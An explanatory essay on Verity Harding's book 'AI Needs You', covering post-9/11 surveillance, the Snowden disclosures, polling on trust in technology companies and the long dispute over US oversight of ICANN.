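# Verity Harding on surveillance after 9/11 and the loss of public trust in technology

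## What does Verity Harding argue about the internet after 9/11?

Verity Harding is a British technology policy specialist who has worked for a deputy prime minister, Google and the AI laboratory DeepMind. Princeton University Press published Harding's book *AI Needs You* in 2024. The book's last chapter before the conclusion, "Trust and Terror", covers the internet after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Harding argues that state surveillance and companies' collection of personal data together broke the trust that the open internet had depended on, and that developers are now building AI while that trust is still damaged.

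Harding connects intelligence agencies' use of the internet after 2001 with the administration of internet names and addresses, which governments have quarrelled over for more than twenty years. Most writers treat these subjects separately.

### From Whitehall to Google

Harding studied history and then went into politics. She became a special adviser (a political appointee who serves a minister) to Nick Clegg, the Liberal Democrat leader and deputy prime minister in Britain's coalition government of 2010 to 2015. She focused on national security in that role, according to her Bennett School of Public Policy staff biography, *Verity Harding*. In a podcast interview written up in Marshall's *Who's responsible for AI?* (2024), she recalls working "quite heavily" on legislation to update the security services' powers for the digital age.

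She does not name the legislation, but the dates and the description fit the draft Communications Data Bill, which the Home Secretary, Theresa May, put forward in 2012. The bill would have required internet and phone companies to keep records for 12 months of each customer's browsing, email, calls and messages. The records would have covered who contacted whom and when, but not the content.

A joint committee of MPs and peers examined the draft bill and found it much too wide. Clause 1 would have let the Home Secretary order any provider to retain any kind of communications data, which the government defended as a way to future-proof the law. The committee's chair, Lord Blencathra, could see only three kinds of missing data that would help investigators: data matching internet addresses to particular users, data on which services a user had reached, and data from overseas companies serving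 British customers. He called the bill's breadth "overkill", according to UK Parliament's *Report on the Draft Communications Data Bill published* (2012). He also wanted citizens to go about their lives without the fear, "however unjustified", that the state was monitoring their every move. So a senior parliamentarian was already treating public trust as something a surveillance law could damage six months before June 2013, when journalists began publishing the classified documents on US and British surveillance that the contractor Edward Snowden had given them.

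The committee thought a narrower bill could work, but Clegg would not accept one. In April 2013, amid reports of a redraft with concessions to his party, he told a radio phone-in that the "snooper's charter" was "not going to happen" while the Liberal Democrats were in government, according to BBC News' *Nick Clegg*. The coalition ended when the Conservatives won a majority in 2015, and Parliament passed a related law, the Investigatory Powers Act, the following year.

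Harding told her interviewer that the episode showed her how little the politicians who had to regulate technology knew about it, and how wide the gap was between them and the technologists. She then left for Google, and remembers the first Snowden disclosures coming out between the two jobs. The official record is consistent with this. On 30 June 2013 ACOBA (2013), the committee that vets the jobs ministers and officials take after leaving government, published its conditional approval of her move to Google UK as public policy manager. Later biographies, such as Jesus College, Cambridge's *Verity Harding*, call her Google's head of security policy in Europe, a title she seems to have gained after she arrived. In about 2016 she moved to DeepMind, which Google had bought two years earlier, and became its first global head of policy. She also helped found the Partnership on AI, a forum for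 companies, academics and civil society groups.

This career lets Harding describe from the inside how government and technology companies misread each other, which few people can do. In government, she worked on a proposal to widen official access to data. At Google, which earns its money from data, she explained digital privacy and civil liberties to politicians after the disclosures.

Harding's career gives her an interest in where the blame falls. She spent a decade at Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to the University of Cambridge's *Verity Harding*. She researched the history of technology governance at Cambridge while on secondment from DeepMind, and now runs a consultancy that advises chief executives on AI. When a former Google executive blames intelligence agencies for the loss of trust, her old employer is at worst the second culprit. A reviewer on the news platform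 Nordot complained that she keeps to "the mores of Silicon Valley" and leaves out matters that would upset its entrepreneurs, such as how much tax their companies pay. Yet the same review quotes her verdict on the industry: "Trust is waning. Greed is winning." She does criticise the companies, so the fair worry is how she divides the blame between them and the state.

### Three histories, one of them in two parts

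Harding looks for lessons about AI in three earlier technologies: the space race, in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and the internet. According to the publisher's description of her book, she rejects the common comparison between AI and the atomic bomb. She said in a podcast interview that technology companies tend to believe their work is unprecedented, and that her training as a historian made her doubt it. Her example from the space race is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, in which Cold War rivals accepted limits. In the case of IVF, a country debated the technology and arrived at boundaries that the public could accept.

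Harding makes 9/11 the turning point in her history of the internet because the US government's aims for the network changed after the attacks. In the 1990s the government was preparing to give up its remaining control over the network's central functions. After 9/11 it kept that control and also wanted the intelligence that the network could yield. Harding gives the internet two chapters and her other subjects one each. "Purpose and Profit" covers the period up to 9/11 and "Trust and Terror" continues from there, a division she kept in the 2025 paperback. A historian of online advertising would probably divide the story elsewhere, since Google was already selling advertisements alongside search results in 2000.

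The law professor Simon Chesterman, reviewing the book in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), criticises Harding's choice of cases. He finds its starting point, the Second World War, "somewhat arbitrary" and notes that she largely confines herself to the United States and Britain. He also thinks the three histories are "curious examples" to use in arguing for public participation, because private interests now drive space exploration and the openness of the internet allowed tools of surveillance to spread. Harding partly meets the objection about the internet in "Trust and Terror", where she treats the internet's history as a warning as well as a model.

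### Names, numbers and ICANN

Computers on the internet reach one another by numerical addresses. People prefer names, and the domain name system converts one into the other. Suppose someone types example.org into a browser. A program, the resolver, sends a query to one of the root servers, which hold the master list of endings such as .org, .com and .uk. The reply gives the location of the directory for .org. The resolver queries that directory and receives the location of the server responsible for example.org, and from that server it gets the number. (Resolvers store recent answers, so they can usually skip most of this.)

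The arrangement works because everyone consults the same root. If two lists gave different locations for .org, the same name would lead to different places depending on who typed it. Somebody therefore has to keep the list, and somebody has to make sure no two networks receive the same block of addresses.

For years a few American engineers did this informally, with US government funding. In 1998 the government brought about the creation of the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, or ICANN, a non-profit body that coordinates names and addresses. Georgia Tech, describing a history of the subject by its professor Milton Mueller, says that ICANN was meant to replace the informal American system with an international model led by the private sector. The replacement was incomplete, because ICANN performed the central functions under a contract with the US government. Other countries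 disliked this. Treaties had governed the world's telephone and postal networks for more than a century, as APNIC's *Internet governance in 2023* (2023) observes, and here a single state stood at the apex of the structure. (APNIC is the registry that distributes internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region.)

ICANN became the best-known example of multistakeholder governance, in which governments make rules together with companies, engineers and civil society. It is one of many bodies in the field, and Hendrix, in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us*, mentions a list of nearly 200 acronyms for the field's organisations, documents and meetings. Specialists disagree about how much the word "multistakeholder" means. In the Internet Governance Project's *The Power to Govern Ourselves* (2024), Mueller asks whether, after almost thirty years of experience, it is a catchword or a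 real change in how people govern.

Harding praises ICANN as the product of "unglamorous efforts by normal people in meeting rooms trying to make things work" (p. 27), and she calls her book a love letter to democratic policy-making (p. 224). Chesterman cautions that ICANN's success concerns an exceptionally narrow set of disputes, those over unique identifiers. Most questions about AI or surveillance are much harder to define.

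### How a public network became a private one

American government agencies paid for the early internet, and researchers built and used it. Harding says the authorities turned it over to private business during the 1980s and 1990s while barely consulting the public, whose taxes had funded it. Much of her account of these years follows Al Gore, who championed computer networks as a senator from Tennessee and later became vice-president.

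Harding describes the period as "a story of convergence" (p. 126). Baby boomers raised on the promises of 1960s liberalism converged with those who felt betrayed by it. Young modernising politicians found common ground with business magnates, and the engineers of the "internet community" with the officials who had to regulate them. In January 2025, Harding wrote on Bluesky that her book covers how Democrats and Republicans came together on internet privatisation and deregulation in the 1990s, and what that can teach people about AI today. If both parties wanted the same thing, voters had no obvious way to choose another course, which would help to explain why such a large transfer took place with so little argument.

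Harding dates the internet's privatisation earlier than some writers do. Ben Tarnoff, who has also written a history of it, says that it began in 1995 in an interview with the Review of Democracy, *Why Waste Our Data in Online Malls?* (2022). That year, the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, retired the long-distance backbone it had been funding and left the traffic to commercial carriers. The two accounts are compatible, since private firms were already helping to run the backbone under contract in the late 1980s.

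Tarnoff's larger point matters more for Harding's argument. He describes privatisation as a process that began with the sale of the cables in 1995 and continued for many years, as businesses worked the profit motive into every layer of the network. This commercial capture turned a publicly funded network into one shaped by companies that profit from users' data. Much of it happened after 2001, while state surveillance was also growing, so dividing the story at 9/11 separates the start of the commercial change from most of its consequences.

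### The argument in steps

Harding described most of the sequence in a July 2024 interview with DataCamp, an online school for data skills, and the last step comes from the book.

1. The US government let a publicly funded network pass into private hands in the 1980s and 1990s, and hardly consulted the public about it.
2. In 1998, under President Bill Clinton, it promised to end its oversight of the newly founded ICANN.
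3. Under President George W. Bush it went back on that promise and kept the oversight.
4. After the 9/11 attacks it greatly expanded surveillance. This came to include bulk collection, the gathering of communications or records of whole populations and not only of named suspects.
5. In 2013 the Snowden disclosures exposed the programmes to the world.
6. The United States lost standing abroad as the guardian of an open internet.
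7. Companies and governments are now developing AI in an atmosphere of "shattered trust" (pp. 210–11).

Most of these steps are events that anyone can look up, but the argument depends on the connections between them. Surveillance mattered to ICANN because of the US government's reputation. The government was asking other countries to accept its special position on the understanding that it would not abuse it, and then they learned what its agencies had been doing elsewhere on the same network. Oversight of ICANN gave the US government no access to anybody's email. The root list contains the locations of directories and nothing about what people write or read, so the agencies would have needed other means to intercept traffic, whoever supervised ICANN.

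However, other states were already objecting to the American role at a United Nations summit in 2003, ten years before Snowden's disclosures. The disclosures cannot have created that mistrust, but they could have deepened it and made the American position harder to defend.

In Harding's account, companies benefit from privatisation at the beginning and are then barely mentioned until AI arrives. They are more prominent in Chesterman's summary of the book, which says that after the disclosures, people realised that the economic model of the digital world also relied on corporations harvesting vast amounts of data.

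### Whose trust in whom

Harding concludes that "Artificial Intelligence is being built in an environment of shattered trust", and then names the parties involved, in pairs.

The most familiar loss of trust was between citizens and their governments, after people discovered that democratic states had been collecting their communications without telling them.

Governments and powerful corporations could also distrust each other. Companies learned that agencies had exploited their systems or their customers' data, and governments faced firms that had grown too large to control easily. A state that wants to regulate AI needs information and cooperation from the companies with which it has this history.

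The remaining pair is liberal democracy and authoritarianism, which Harding calls "political ideologies". This is an odd fit, since democracies and dictatorships had little trust in each other to begin with. Harding most likely means that democracies lost an advantage over their authoritarian rivals. They had presented themselves as the safer guardians of a global network, but after 2013 an authoritarian government could reply that democracies spied on it too.

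The passage doesn't mention the public's trust in companies, which is what most people mean by "trust in tech". In her interview, Harding puts even more emphasis on trust between states, particularly on whether other countries would go on accepting American leadership of the internet. A fall in that kind of trust would appear in votes at international conferences and in the terms on which governments cooperate. Opinion polls about Google or Facebook measure public trust in companies, which need not change in step with trust between states, since a government can denounce American surveillance at the United Nations while its citizens go on using American email.

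## What did Snowden reveal, and did it cost technology companies the public's trust?

Before 2001, an American intelligence agency that wanted to tap a line inside the United States generally had to name its target. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) required it to show a secret court probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or an agent of one. After 9/11 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, began collecting them on a far larger scale under a secret authorisation from President Bush. A public legal basis came years later.

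### How the law caught up

Congress passed the Patriot Act 43 days after the attacks. Section 215 let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. Few readers would have taken that as permission to collect the whole country's phone records. David Medine, chairman of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent watchdog within the executive branch, told Congress how the collection developed (*Statement of David Medine*, 2014). From late 2001 the NSA gathered the records on presidential authority alone, which Bush renewed every 30 to 45 days. In May 2006 the FISA court accepted section 215 as the legal basis instead. No judge of that court wrote an opinion explaining why until August 2013, after Snowden had exposed the programme.

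Bush had also authorised the NSA to intercept the contents of international calls and emails without going to the court. The New York Times reported this in December 2005. The government then sought the court's approval, and Congress passed a temporary law in 2007 and a lasting one in 2008, which added section 702 to FISA. Under section 702, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify each year the categories of intelligence they want. The court reviews the certification and the rules for choosing targets and handling data, but does not see a list of targets. Targets must be foreigners whom the agencies reasonably believe to be abroad.

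Some of what Snowden disclosed was already public. In 2006 USA Today reported that the NSA held the call records of about 200 million customers of AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth. Snowden added documentary evidence, including a court order, internal slides, and the names of programmes and companies, so officials could no longer decline to comment and wait for the story to pass.

### Four ways of obtaining data

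The first story, on 5 June 2013, was about the phone records. The FISA court's order, renewed about every ninety days, required certain phone companies to hand over nearly all their call records daily. The records showed the numbers, time and length of each call but not the conversation. The NSA stored them for five years. Before analysts could search from a number, one of 22 designated officials had to find "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was linked to terrorism. The search then spread in three "hops", first to everyone in contact with that number, then to their contacts, and then to those people's contacts. If everyone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, three hops from one suspect would reach a million numbers.

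PRISM, which became public the next day, collected the contents of messages from internet companies. The Washington Post's original report, in the archive of The Pulitzer Prizes, described the agencies as "tapping directly into the central servers" of nine firms. Google, Facebook, Apple and Yahoo denied giving direct access. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) describes a process closer to the companies' version. The government picks a "selector", such as an email address, and sends it to the provider with a legal directive. The provider must turn over communications to or from that address. The companies were therefore supplying their users' messages without opening their servers to the NSA, and secrecy rules kept them from explaining how many.

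The Guardian reported on 21 June 2013 that GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, was tapping the fibre-optic cables that carry internet traffic in and out of the country, under a programme called Tempora. GCHQ kept the contents for up to three days and the metadata (who contacted whom, and when) for up to thirty, so that analysts could search the traffic later. It needed help from the firms that ran the cables, but not from the email or social media companies whose users' messages travelled along them.

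MUSCULAR, an operation in which the NSA and GCHQ copied traffic from Google's and Yahoo's private cables, became public that October. The companies used the cables to synchronise copies of users' data kept in several countries, sometimes moving a person's entire email archive. According to the Tico Times' *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013), a reprint of the Washington Post's investigation, GCHQ fed the traffic into a buffer that held three to five days' worth. NSA software unpacked the companies' internal data formats, and filters discarded what the agency didn't want, including the output of Google's web crawler. In one 30-day period the operation sent 181,280,466 new records to NSA headquarters.

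Google and Yahoo were already handing over data under PRISM, but the NSA also broke into their networks, largely because different rules applied abroad. Inside the United States, the agency had to work through section 702, one selector at a time and under the FISA court's rules. Outside the country, where that court had no jurisdiction, the NSA operated under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order with looser restrictions, and could presume that anyone using a foreign data link was a foreigner. Copying whole data streams like this would have been illegal on American soil, and a FISA court judge had ruled against a much smaller version in 2011. But Google's engineers moved mailboxes between continents for speed and safety, so an American's email could be protected by the statute in one data centre and lose most of that protection on the way to the next.

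Google's chief lawyer said the company was "outraged", Democracy Now! reported in *NSA Secretly Breaking Into Google, Yahoo Data Links* (2013). Google had already begun encrypting the links between its data centres, and its head of security engineering called the contest with government agencies "an arms race". These responses are the clearest evidence for one of the broken relationships Harding describes, the one between governments and corporations.

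### What advertising had to do with it

PRISM could supply only what the companies had kept in readable form, and the advertising business gave them reasons to keep a great deal. Google's Gmail, for example, scanned users' messages to choose advertisements until 2017. A company that makes money this way needs software that can read the messages, and a government can demand whatever that software can read. Advertisers paid for stores of personal data that no democratic legislature would have funded for the police, and the agencies needed only the legal power to draw on them.

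The messaging app Signal keeps little data about its users and encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. When it received a grand jury subpoena in October 2026 (in a criminal case, not under FISA), it could provide only the time the account was created and the date of its last connection, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

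Advertising does not explain all of it. Phone companies kept call records to bill their customers long before the web existed. Apple earns most of its money from devices, yet it lists photos, email and device backups among the data that FISA orders can cover. People like being able to recover their photos after losing a phone, and a company that can restore those photos can usually also give them to a court.

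The link is more direct when personal data is sold. Data brokers collect information about people, much of it from apps and advertising systems, and sell it. Governments can buy it like anyone else, without an order. On 12 November 2026 more than 25 civil society groups asked Congress to close this "data broker loophole".

### What courts and legislators did next

The Oversight Board concluded that section 215 had never authorised the phone records programme. The records had no connection to any particular FBI investigation when the NSA collected them, and a whole nation's calls could not all be "relevant" to one. The law covered records a company already had, while the order demanded new ones every day. The law also allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records. Medine told Congress that the Board could not find one case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism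 investigation involving a threat to the United States. In seven years it had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack. But the Board saw no sign that officials had abused the records, and two of its five members dissented from the recommendation to shut the programme down.

A federal appeals court in New York also found the programme unlawful in May 2015, and the following month Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection under section 215. Phone companies kept their own records, and with the FISA court's approval the NSA could request those within two hops of a specific search term, meaning its direct contacts and their contacts. The Act also let the court hear from independent lawyers, not only the government. The NSA stopped using this narrower system in 2019, and section 215 lapsed in 2020.

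Another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled that September that the old programme had broken the law and was probably unconstitutional. EPIC's *Appeals Court* (2020) noted that the court rejected the argument that people lose their privacy rights in call records because a phone company holds them. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, had filed a brief in the case. The challenge came from four Somali immigrants convicted of sending money to the militant group al-Shabaab. Lawfare's *NSA Bulk Phone Data Collection Unlawful, Appeals Court Rules* explains that the judges upheld their convictions but rejected officials' claims that evidence from the programme had convicted them.

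The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board viewed Section 702 much more favourably. It judged the programme valuable, found that the statute clearly authorised PRISM, and considered the core of the programme constitutional. It worried about Americans whose messages the agencies collect because they were writing to a foreign target. Agencies can later search the collected data for those Americans by name, without a warrant. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2021 that bulk interception could be lawful in principle but that the British regime behind Tempora had lacked adequate safeguards.

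The warrantless searches have put section 702 in doubt. A 2024 law renewed it until 20 April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. Congress then extended it twice for short periods. The second time, the Senate declined to take up a three-year renewal that the House had passed, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The House voted against a further extension on 11 June, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), and the law lapsed the next day for the first time since 2008.

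The surveillance has not stopped. The FISA court had reportedly approved a year of collection in March, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders stay in force until they expire. Companies must comply until the orders expire on 17 March 2027, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. After that, without a new law, the government would generally need an individual order for each target, as it did before 2001.

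Democratic support collapsed in the spring, when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees now want to renew the law before the new Congress sits. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that one plan is to attach it to the annual defence bill. Negotiators had not settled the matter by mid-November.

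The programme is much bigger than it was when Snowden exposed it. The Director of National Intelligence reported 89,138 targets for 2013 and an estimated 349,823 for 2025. Meanwhile, the FBI's searches for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. After thirteen years of argument, Americans have gained some protection and foreigners very little. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* points out that even the warrant reformers want would cover only searches for Americans. This supports Harding's emphasis on trust between states, since other countries' citizens have the least reason to feel reassured.

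### Did Americans blame the companies?

Americans turned against the surveillance. In July 2013, 50% approved of the government's data collection and 44% disapproved, according to the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. By January 2014, 40% approved and 53% disapproved.

Americans did not turn against the technology companies in the same way. Pew has asked them whether these companies have a positive or negative effect on the way things are going in the country. The share answering "positive" was 68% in 2010, three years before the disclosures, and 71% in 2015, two years after them. It then fell to 50% by 2019, while the negative share rose from 17% to 33%, as Doherty and Kiley (2019) reported in *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies' impact on the U.S.* The question measures general approval more than trust, and polls five years apart could miss a dip and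 a recovery. Still, if Snowden had destroyed Americans' trust in the industry, the 2015 poll should have shown some sign of it.

Studies of behaviour did find an effect, at least on what people looked up. Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, took 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, drawn from keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. He followed their monthly traffic from January 2012 to August 2014 and tested whether the pattern changed in June 2013. Views dropped suddenly by about 20%, and their earlier upward trend reversed. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, examined Google data on the popularity of 282 search terms in 11 countries. After the disclosures, searches fell for terms that survey respondents thought might get them into trouble with the US government.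 Outside the United States, searches for personally sensitive terms also fell.

These results show fear of the state more than distrust of companies. Wikipedia belongs to a non-profit organisation and carries no advertising. Marthews and Tucker's subjects avoided certain words, but the data cannot show that they left Google. The public also did not adopt new habits on a large scale. Sören Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015) found that interest in privacy rose briefly after the first stories and then faded, with little lasting change in what people did online. In a Pew survey from the winter of 2014–15, 34% of the Americans who had heard of the surveillance programmes said they had taken at least one step to hide information from the government. People may overstate what they have done when talking to pollsters, and one step could be as small as changing a privacy setting.

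The Cambridge Analytica scandal is a more likely cause of the later fall in trust. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained Facebook data through a personality quiz app. About 270,000 people installed the app, but Facebook then let apps collect information about users' friends too, so it gathered data on up to 87 million people. The Guardian reported on the harvesting in December 2015, and few people noticed. In March 2018, a whistleblower came forward and the story was linked to Trump's victory, and Facebook's reputation suffered immediately. The Ponemon Institute, which surveys attitudes to privacy, found that the share of Facebook users who believed the company was committed to protecting their information fell from 79% in 2017 to 27% after the scandal.

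Russian interference in the 2016 election, false news and complaints of political bias also hurt the industry in those years, and the Pew figures cannot be used to separate their effects. But none of these concerned the NSA. The American polls suggest that the realisation about corporate data harvesting, which Chesterman describes in summarising the book, came about five years after the disclosures, and that a scandal about Facebook and an election did more than the disclosures to cause it.

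### When did the damage begin?

If the business model damaged public trust, the account should perhaps begin before 9/11. In *Profit over Privacy*, Matthew Crain (2021) traces that model to the policies of the 1990s. The Clinton administration's 1997 framework for electronic commerce let the private sector lead and favored self-regulation on privacy. Advertisers built systems to track people across the web, and no federal law stopped them. On this view, government surveillance came later and used data that companies had already collected.

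The Pentagon's research agency funded the Arpanet, the internet's forerunner, and in *Surveillance Valley*, Yasha Levine (2018) ties that work to the agency's counterinsurgency research during the Vietnam War. He also cites a 1975 NBC report that the army had used the network to move its files on American protesters. If he is right, surveillance was among the network's purposes from the start, rather than a corruption of an open network after 2001. There is good evidence that the military funded and used the network, but much weaker evidence that surveillance shaped its design, since the engineers who built it mainly wanted distant researchers to be able to share scarce computers.

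Harding can fairly easily answer Levine that people lose trust when they learn of surveillance, which may be decades after it began. The Drug Enforcement Administration had been collecting records of Americans' calls to certain countries since 1992, and this did not harm public trust while it stayed secret.

Crain's dating is harder to dismiss, but much of it is consistent with Harding's own history, which begins with the handover to private business. There is also a good argument that 9/11 was a turning point for commercial data collection. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, asked Congress for an online privacy law. Shoshana Zuboff (2019), in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, argues that the attacks ended the momentum for such a law, because a government that suddenly wanted more data had little reason to stop companies from gathering it. That would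 make the state partly responsible for the business model that Americans later resented, even if they never blamed the NSA for it.

The companies now building AI face a sceptical public. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and reported the following April that 59% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, while 62% doubted that the government would regulate it effectively. A 2025 survey by Gallup and Bentley University found that only 31% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly "some" or "a lot", though that was up from 21% in 2023.

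## How did surveillance affect the fight over who runs the internet?

Harding's evidence about trust between states comes from the long dispute over US oversight of ICANN, which Clinton promised to end and Bush kept.

### The promise of 1998

The Commerce Department's policy, published in the Federal Register (1998) that June, was that the government "should end its role in the Internet number and name address system", provided this did not disrupt the network. Under a February draft, the handover was expected to be complete by 30 September 2000, according to Galexia's *New plan for domain names* (1998). The department kept that date when it signed an agreement with ICANN in November.

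The deadline slipped while Clinton was still president. On 4 September 2000 ICANN (2000) announced an extension of up to a year. Its remaining tasks included adding new endings to compete with .com, letting internet users elect some of the board, and reaching agreements with the organisations that ran country endings such as .uk. ICANN's president, Mike Roberts, said that "the end is in sight" and expected to need no more time. But ICANN's *MoU with U.S. Department of Commerce and Root-Server CRADA* (2001) records that the board approved another extension on 10 September 2001, the day before the attacks. It ran to September 2002.

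So 9/11 cannot explain why the government missed its original deadline or the next one. Milton Mueller, the dispute's historian, blames much of the delay on ICANN. Its early instability and weak accountability were part of the reason the US kept control, according to *New Book Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025), a summary from the Internet Governance Project, which Mueller runs. He told Hendrix that when internet users did elect critics to the board, the other directors shut them out of decisions, and ICANN later abolished the elections. American officials concluded that they could not yet give up control.

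The Bush administration clearly reversed course on 30 June 2005, abandoning a handover that officials had been postponing. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency in charge, said the government would "maintain its historic role" in authorising changes to the root list. *U.S. Principles on the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing System* (2005) gave the internet's importance to the world economy as the reason. The Obama administration let the 1998 agreement end in 2009 and gave international reviewers a part in assessing ICANN, but it kept the separate contract that covered the root.

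### What American oversight allowed

If the organisation that runs .fr, France's internet ending, wanted to move its directory to a new server, it sent a request to ICANN. ICANN's staff checked the request and passed it to NTIA, part of the US Commerce Department. An NTIA official authorised the change after confirming that ICANN had followed the procedure. Verisign, an American company, then edited the master list and distributed it to the root servers. The i2Coalition, an industry group, calls the Commerce Department a "middleman" in this process.

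Lawrence Strickling, who headed NTIA under Obama, regarded the work as essentially clerical. His officials checked paperwork but did not decide which domain endings should exist, and if the checks had stopped, internet users would have noticed no difference.

Other governments worried about what the United States could do in a crisis. If Washington had ordered the removal of .ir, Iran's country domain, and the operators had obeyed, people elsewhere would have lost access to Iranian sites as the records stored by their resolvers expired. The United States never did this to any country, but few states would willingly leave a rival with that power just because the rival had not used it yet.

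The United States had also shown that it could influence ICANN without changing the root. In August 2005, after thousands of Americans wrote to object, the Commerce Department asked ICANN to delay approval of .xxx, an ending for pornography sites. Some other governments also had doubts, and ICANN did not approve it until 2011. In March 2012 the department rejected ICANN's bid to renew its contract, saying no bidder had met the requirements. ICANN bid again and won the contract that July. Strickling's description was accurate for the department's routine work, but the government's real leverage was its power to choose the contractor.

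### What states proposed at Dubai

*Internet Governance and International Law* (Fidler, 2013) recounts that China, with support from developing countries, had proposed an international internet organisation and a treaty before the United Nations summit of 2003. The summit's second phase, in 2005, produced only a discussion forum with no power to make decisions. The argument resumed in Dubai in December 2012, when the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, met to revise a 1988 telecommunications treaty.

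Harding overstates the challenge at Dubai when she describes it as a plan to disband ICANN. Russia's proposal would have given states "equal rights to manage the Internet", including the right to assign names and numbers and take them back. The passage Fidler quotes does not mention ICANN. RIPE NCC, the registry that distributes addresses in Europe and the Middle East, describes the proposal in *WCIT 12* as concerning each state's rights within its own jurisdiction. The Los Angeles Times' *Russia backs off plan that would place more regulation on Internet* is closest to Harding's reading. It reported that the plan would have taken the allocation of addresses away from ICANN. That would have left ICANN with much less to do, but it would still have existed.

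The conference never voted on Russia's proposal. After a website leaked a version backed by China, Saudi Arabia, Algeria, Sudan and the United Arab Emirates, the United States threatened to block it and the sponsors withdrew it, according to BBC News' *Russia backtracks on internet governance proposals*. A weaker clause, about naming and numbering resources used within a country's territory, stayed in the draft for a few more days. The finished treaty did not mention the internet, but a non-binding resolution adopted alongside it declared that all governments should have "an equal role and responsibility" in governing the internet.

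Of the 144 delegations entitled to vote, 89 signed the treaty and 55 did not. Russia, China and Iran signed, but so did Brazil and South Korea, according to the official list of signatories, ITU's *WCIT 12*. The United States, Canada, Japan and the members of the European Union were among those that did not. Not all of the 55 were firm opponents, since some needed to consult their governments before signing, as the ITU's secretary-general acknowledged in ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai*.

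The delegates voted on a line in the preamble about states' right of access to telecommunications services. According to EDRi's *WCIT*, an account from a network of European digital rights groups, Iran called the vote and the line passed by 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions. The Internet Governance Project found that African states had proposed the wording because countries such as Sudan had complained for years that American sanctions could cut them off from internet services. Western media instead saw the line as an opening for governments to control content. The African states' grievance was about American power over the network, which fits Harding's argument, but it had nothing to do with surveillance.

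### Protests from allies

Journalists published the first Snowden documents six months later. In October 2013 Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, called Obama about evidence that American agencies had monitored her mobile phone, and said publicly that spying among friends was unacceptable. Germany, which had stood with the United States in refusing to sign at Dubai, now had a grievance of its own.

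Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, postponed a state visit to Washington after reports that the NSA had intercepted her communications and spied on the state oil company, Petrobras. In September 2013 she told the UN General Assembly that the surveillance broke international law, and called for international rules on the use of the internet. Brazil and Germany then sponsored a resolution on privacy in the digital age, which the Assembly adopted without a vote in December.

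The bodies that ran the internet's technical systems also distanced themselves from the US government. On 7 October 2013 the heads of ICANN, the main standards organisations and the five regional address registries met in Montevideo. In a joint statement, they said the surveillance had undermined users' trust around the world, and called for faster globalisation of ICANN and its central functions. ICANN worked under contract to the US government, so its chief executive, Fadi Chehadé, was asking the government to give up its oversight of his own organisation. Two days later he met Rousseff, and they agreed to hold a conference in Brazil.

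That conference, NETmundial, took place in São Paulo in April 2014. Mueller regards it as the high point of multistakeholder governance. Speakers from governments, business and civil society queued separately and took turns, so ministers had no priority over activists. The closing statement said mass and arbitrary surveillance undermines trust in the internet and in the system that governs it, which is close to Harding's thesis. Many campaigners wanted stronger language, while Russia and India were publicly unhappy with the outcome. A follow-up project, the NETmundial Initiative, later failed. Strickling thought its organisers had imposed it from above without winning over business or the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes the open internet.

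### Giving up the contract

On 14 March 2014, about six weeks before NETmundial, NTIA announced that it intended to "transition key Internet domain name functions to the global multi-stakeholder community" (quoted in CircleID's *ICANN's Accountability and Transparency*, 2022). It asked ICANN to organise a plan, which had to preserve the security and openness of the system. NTIA would not accept a government or an intergovernmental body such as the ITU as its replacement.

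People who had distrusted ICANN for years saw a chance to reform it. They insisted that it become answerable to its own community before the government gave up oversight, and NTIA agreed to make this a condition. ICANN rewrote its bylaws to let community representatives reject its budget and remove directors. The negotiations took so long that NTIA extended the contract for a year, to 30 September 2016. Strickling said afterwards that participants had worked more than 26,000 hours, exchanged 33,000 mailing-list messages and held more than 600 meetings, according to Coleman (2016), in *Annual Meeting Report*.

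Republicans in Congress tried to slow or stop the handover, known as the IANA transition. The House of Representatives passed a bill in June 2015 to let Congress review any plan, but it never became law. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, argued that Obama was giving the internet to Russia and China and that censorship would follow. Donald Trump's presidential campaign came out against the handover in September 2016. Cruz failed to block the handover through a government spending bill, and on 30 September a federal judge in Texas refused a request from four states to halt it. The contract expired, and the handover took effect on 1 October.

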